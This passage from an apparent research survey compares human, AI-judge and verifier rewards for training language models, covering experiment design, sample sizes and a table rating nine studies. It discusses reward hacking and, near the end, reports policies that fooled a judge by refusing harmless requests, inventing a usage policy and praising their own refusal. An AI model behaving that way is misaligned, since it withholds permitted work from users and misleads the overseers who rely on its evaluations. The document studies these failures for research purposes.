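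An evaluator can overlap too much with the training signal of one arm, even when the team knows about the overlap. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), the arms trained with an AI judge generally scored higher on response quality, but the evaluation measured quality with the same prompt the judge had used in training. The problem also arises with human evaluators. In 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the people whose labels had trained it.

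### A three-arm experiment

Short programming tasks would suit a comparison of all three reward sources, because programmers and AI judges can read a program and tests can check it. Suppose a team has 6,000 tasks and uses 4,000 for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 1,000 for the final evaluation. One model writes two programs for each training task. Programmers, an AI judge and a set of tests then each mark all 8,000 programs as right or wrong.

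The programmers and the judge see the same material: the task description, one program and a page of instructions. Neither can run the program or see the tests, and the programmers work without AI help. Each arm fits a reward model of the same size to its 8,000 marks and trains the policy on the same tasks with the same settings.

Fitting a reward model to test results is unusual, but a comparison of the labels alone requires it, because otherwise the verifier arm would get many more judgments than the others. To also compare the reward sources as they are normally used, the team can add two arms, one in which the AI judge scores new programs during training and one in which the tests do.

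The team could add another arm in which the judge sees the test results before grading each program. This would show how much of any advantage the verifier has comes from the extra information in the tests. The team also needs both control arms from the checklist.

For the final evaluation, programmers from outside the project write a reference program for each of the 1,000 test tasks. The team runs the policy's program and the reference program on thousands of random inputs and compares the outputs. No arm trains on these references, and they are a different kind of check from the handful of tests that supplied the verifier's reward. Ma and colleagues similarly separated the reward from the evaluation in one experiment, where a proof checker provided the reward and software projects' own withheld tests graded the finished repairs.

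Reference programs can contain mistakes, so people should audit a random sample of the results, including programs that passed. The final evaluation measures only whether a program works, so a new group of programmers could also compare the policies' programs side by side, without knowing which arm each program came from, to see whether one source of reward produces code that people prefer to use.

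The team can run the same kind of reference check during training without using it as a reward. Agnihotri and Kapoor checked every arm against their answer key this way, which let them see how well the judge's scores matched the truth as the policy changed. The results must not influence the choice of checkpoint.

The human arm would take a lot of programmer time. If a programmer needs 10 minutes per program, 8,000 marks take about 1,330 hours, and having three people mark each program raises the total to about 4,000 hours.

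### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose the programmers' side-by-side comparisons would favor one arm 55% of the time if the team could collect an unlimited number of them. To have an 80% chance of telling this from a 50% tie, the team needs:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 0.25}{(0.55-0.50)^2}=784$$

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding a difference when the arms are equal, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The 0.25 is the variance of a single choice between two equally good policies. To detect a win rate of 52.5%, which is half as far from a tie, the team would need four times as many comparisons.

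With 784 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for a win rate is about ±3.5 percentage points. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) used 2,000 comparisons for each pair of policies and reports an interval of at most ±2.3 points.

The formula assumes that evaluators compare the two arms directly. If they compare each arm with a third policy, the difference between their win rates has twice the variance, and the team needs 1,568 comparisons per arm. AlpacaFarm used this indirect design with 805 instructions, so it had about a 50% chance of detecting a 5-point difference.

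Comparing three arms with one another takes three tests, each of which can produce a false positive. Dividing the 5% false-positive rate among the tests raises the required sample size from 784 to about 1,050 per pair of arms.

Ties reduce the number of useful comparisons. In the study by Weng and colleagues, the people evaluating the policy recorded ties on 40.7% of prompts. At that rate, a team would need about 1,320 comparisons to get 784 with a winner. Lee and colleagues avoided this by not allowing ties, but then people have to guess when two answers are equally good.

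Comparisons by the same person are not fully independent, because someone who likes one arm's style may keep choosing it. If each person judges 20 pairs and any two of their choices have a correlation of 0.02, the team needs 38% more comparisons than if the choices were independent, or about 1,080 from 54 people. Verdicts from three people on the same pair also add less information than verdicts on three separate pairs. If the three verdicts have a correlation of 0.3, they are worth about 1.9 independent comparisons.

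Training runs usually set a stricter limit. Suppose the true win rate varies from one pair of runs to the next with a standard deviation of $\tau$. With $k$ pairs of runs and $m$ comparisons per pair, the variance of the average win rate is:

$$\frac{\tau^2}{k}+\frac{0.25}{km}$$

More comparisons reduce only the second term. If $\tau$ is 3 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 55% win rate requires:

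| Runs per arm | Comparisons per pair of runs | Total comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | No number is enough | |
| 3 | 4,410 | 13,200 |
| 5 | 360 | 1,800 |
| 8 | 150 | 1,210 |

Going from three runs to five reduces the number of comparisons needed by more than 11,000. The table assumes $\tau$ is known, so a team that has to estimate it from a few runs would need somewhat more runs.

### Human and AI labels on the same pairs

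*RLAIF vs. RLHF* and AlpacaFarm trained policies on human and AI labels for the same pairs of answers. Other studies compare the labels but not policies trained on them.

*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) had Llama 3.1 405B judge human-labeled pairs either by scoring each answer separately or by choosing between the two. The table shows how often its judgments matched the human labels.

| Task | Separate scores | Choice between two |
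|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 72.8% |
| Helpfulness | 74.3% | 68.1% |
| Harmlessness | 81.6% | 60.3% |

The same model's agreement with people varied widely with the form of the question. The paper also trains policies with AI rewards and with a reward model based on human preferences, but its purpose is to test a training algorithm in both settings, not to find out which source is better.

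Smaller judges can do no better than chance at matching human labels. Galatolo and Beloucif found that Qwen3 14B agreed with 47.2% of the human labels in HH-RLHF, compared with 71.2% of the labels in UltraFeedback and 89.9% in Nectar, where AI models produced the labels. The gap may arise because the judge shares preferences with other AI models, but the datasets also contain different prompts and answers, and HH-RLHF's labels are noisy.

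*Under the Surface* (2024) trained small reward models separately on human and AI preferences. In one of its two datasets, the model trained on human preferences predicted 80% of new human preferences but only 67% of the AI's. The model trained on AI preferences predicted 75% of the AI's preferences and 69% of people's. Each set of preferences helped predict the other, but the two were not interchangeable.

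No study on arXiv appears to have trained the same policy on human labels, an AI judge and a verifier in matched arms. Lightman and colleagues used all three kinds of label, but in two separate experiments and without training a policy. *Silence the Judge* and the experiments by Yue and Vance each include at least three kinds of reward, but neither has a human arm.

### The studies judged by the checklist

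The table applies the eight requirements to nine studies that trained policies. "Not met" includes cases where the paper reports nothing that would meet the requirement. A study meets the requirement for controls if it has the controls its own question requires.

| Study | Question | Prompts and answers | Budget | Labelers | Recipe | Seeds | Controls | Evaluator | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
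| Lee and colleagues | Partly met | Met | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Not met | Partly met | Met | Same pairs and new human evaluators, but most differences favor the AI arm |
| AlpacaFarm | Partly met | Met | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Not met | Partly met | Partly met | Equal numbers of labels, but too few runs and comparisons |
| Sharma and colleagues | Met | Partly met | Met | Not met | Partly met | Not met | Met | Not met | The right control for a stronger judge, graded by that judge |
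| Liu and colleagues | Met | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Met | Not met | Partly met | Not met | Good evidence that a gold judge can fail, little on which source is best |
| Wang | Met | Met | Met | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Met | Partly met | Separates the judge from the policy, but with only two small policies |
| Zhou | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met | Partly met | Shows that the judge's labels caused the false acceptances, mostly on problems the policy got wrong |
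| *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met | Partly met | The cleanest design, but it compares two sets of tests |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor | Met | Met | Met | Met | Partly met | Not met | Met | Partly met | Very good controls, with one run per arm |
| Yue and Vance | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met | Partly met | Met | Partly met | Isolates the effect of particular errors, on short factual answers |

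Some of these marks are close calls. Lee and colleagues gave both sources the same pairs but tuned only the judge, which mixed the two questions. Liu and colleagues trained all their judges on the same set of judgments, but the reasoning judges also learned from the gold judge's written reasoning and used more computation. Wang wrote a specification before each stage but acknowledges setting some measures after seeing early results.

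Most of the "partly met" marks for the evaluator are there because the final test used the same kind of check that had rewarded one of the arms, such as a comparison with the right answer. Yue and Vance counted an answer as right if the answer key or Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted it, and both had also served as training rewards. People agreed with Sonnet's verdicts on 93% of the answers they checked, so the overlap probably caused little error there.

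Only the first two studies in the table trained a policy on human labels, and neither reports repeated runs. The studies that meet the most requirements compare AI judges and programs, which can label thousands of answers in every run at little cost.

### Can simulated labelers replace people?

Researchers can keep this advantage by replacing the human labelers with a program or an AI model. Gao and colleagues did this to measure over-optimization, and Liu and colleagues more recently used a gold judge in their experiments. A simulated labeler is cheap, and its labels are correct by definition, so researchers can calculate exactly how often another source is wrong. They can also change one kind of error at a time. Yue and Vance, for example, could reverse 12 chosen verdicts and leave everything else unchanged, which would be impossible with a crowd of human labelers.

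The main objection to simulated labelers is that they leave out human error. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) lists three differences between its simulated labels and realistic human labels. The simulation gives exact scores, while people would find it easier to rank two options. It labels everything, while people could label only a part, and it makes no mistakes. The paper adds random noise to address the last difference and proposes tests with real people as the next step.

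Random noise doesn't simulate errors that follow a pattern well. Yue and Vance compared AI judges with a grader that followed the answer key except for random rejections. When each judge was set to accept as many answers as the answer key did, two of the four judges made Llama refuse 42% and 38% of the former-state capitals it had known. Random rejections at the same strictness made it refuse 4 to 5%. If people make errors that follow a pattern like this, a simulation with the right error rate but random errors would miss most of the damage.

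A simulation can include such patterns on purpose. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to evaluate robots, describes B-Pref, a benchmark whose simulated teachers are irrational in controlled ways. Such a benchmark tests whether a training method can cope with a particular human weakness, but its designers must already know which weaknesses people have and how strong they are.

Training the simulator on human labels avoids some of this guesswork. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) fitted a large reward model to the HH-RLHF labels and sampled simulated preferences from its probabilities, so that different labels could resemble the choices of different people. The reward model predicted about 75% of human labels. Some of its errors reflect noise in those labels, but others may be preferences that the simulator failed to learn. The same simulator evaluated the trained policies, so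 a policy that exploited its mistakes would have appeared to improve.

In the study by Liu and colleagues, the policies that fooled the gold judge did so by refusing harmless requests, inventing a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and adding an assessment praising the refusal. A person who had asked for a short story would probably have noticed that the response didn't contain one.

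This argument applies to using a simulated labeler as the final evaluator, not to using one for training labels. Zhou used an AI judge for the labels and a hidden answer key for the evaluation, so fooling the judge could not raise the measured accuracy. Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so people would have to do the final evaluation.

A simulation could also include human errors directly. Yue and Vance copied one judge's rejections onto the training questions and trained new models without the judge, and those models refused the same kind of question. A team could similarly record people's verdicts on the usual answers to each training question and reuse them in every run, which would make repeated runs with human labels affordable. This would work for short factual answers, which recur often during training, but not for essays, because the policy would keep writing new ones that nobody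 had judged.
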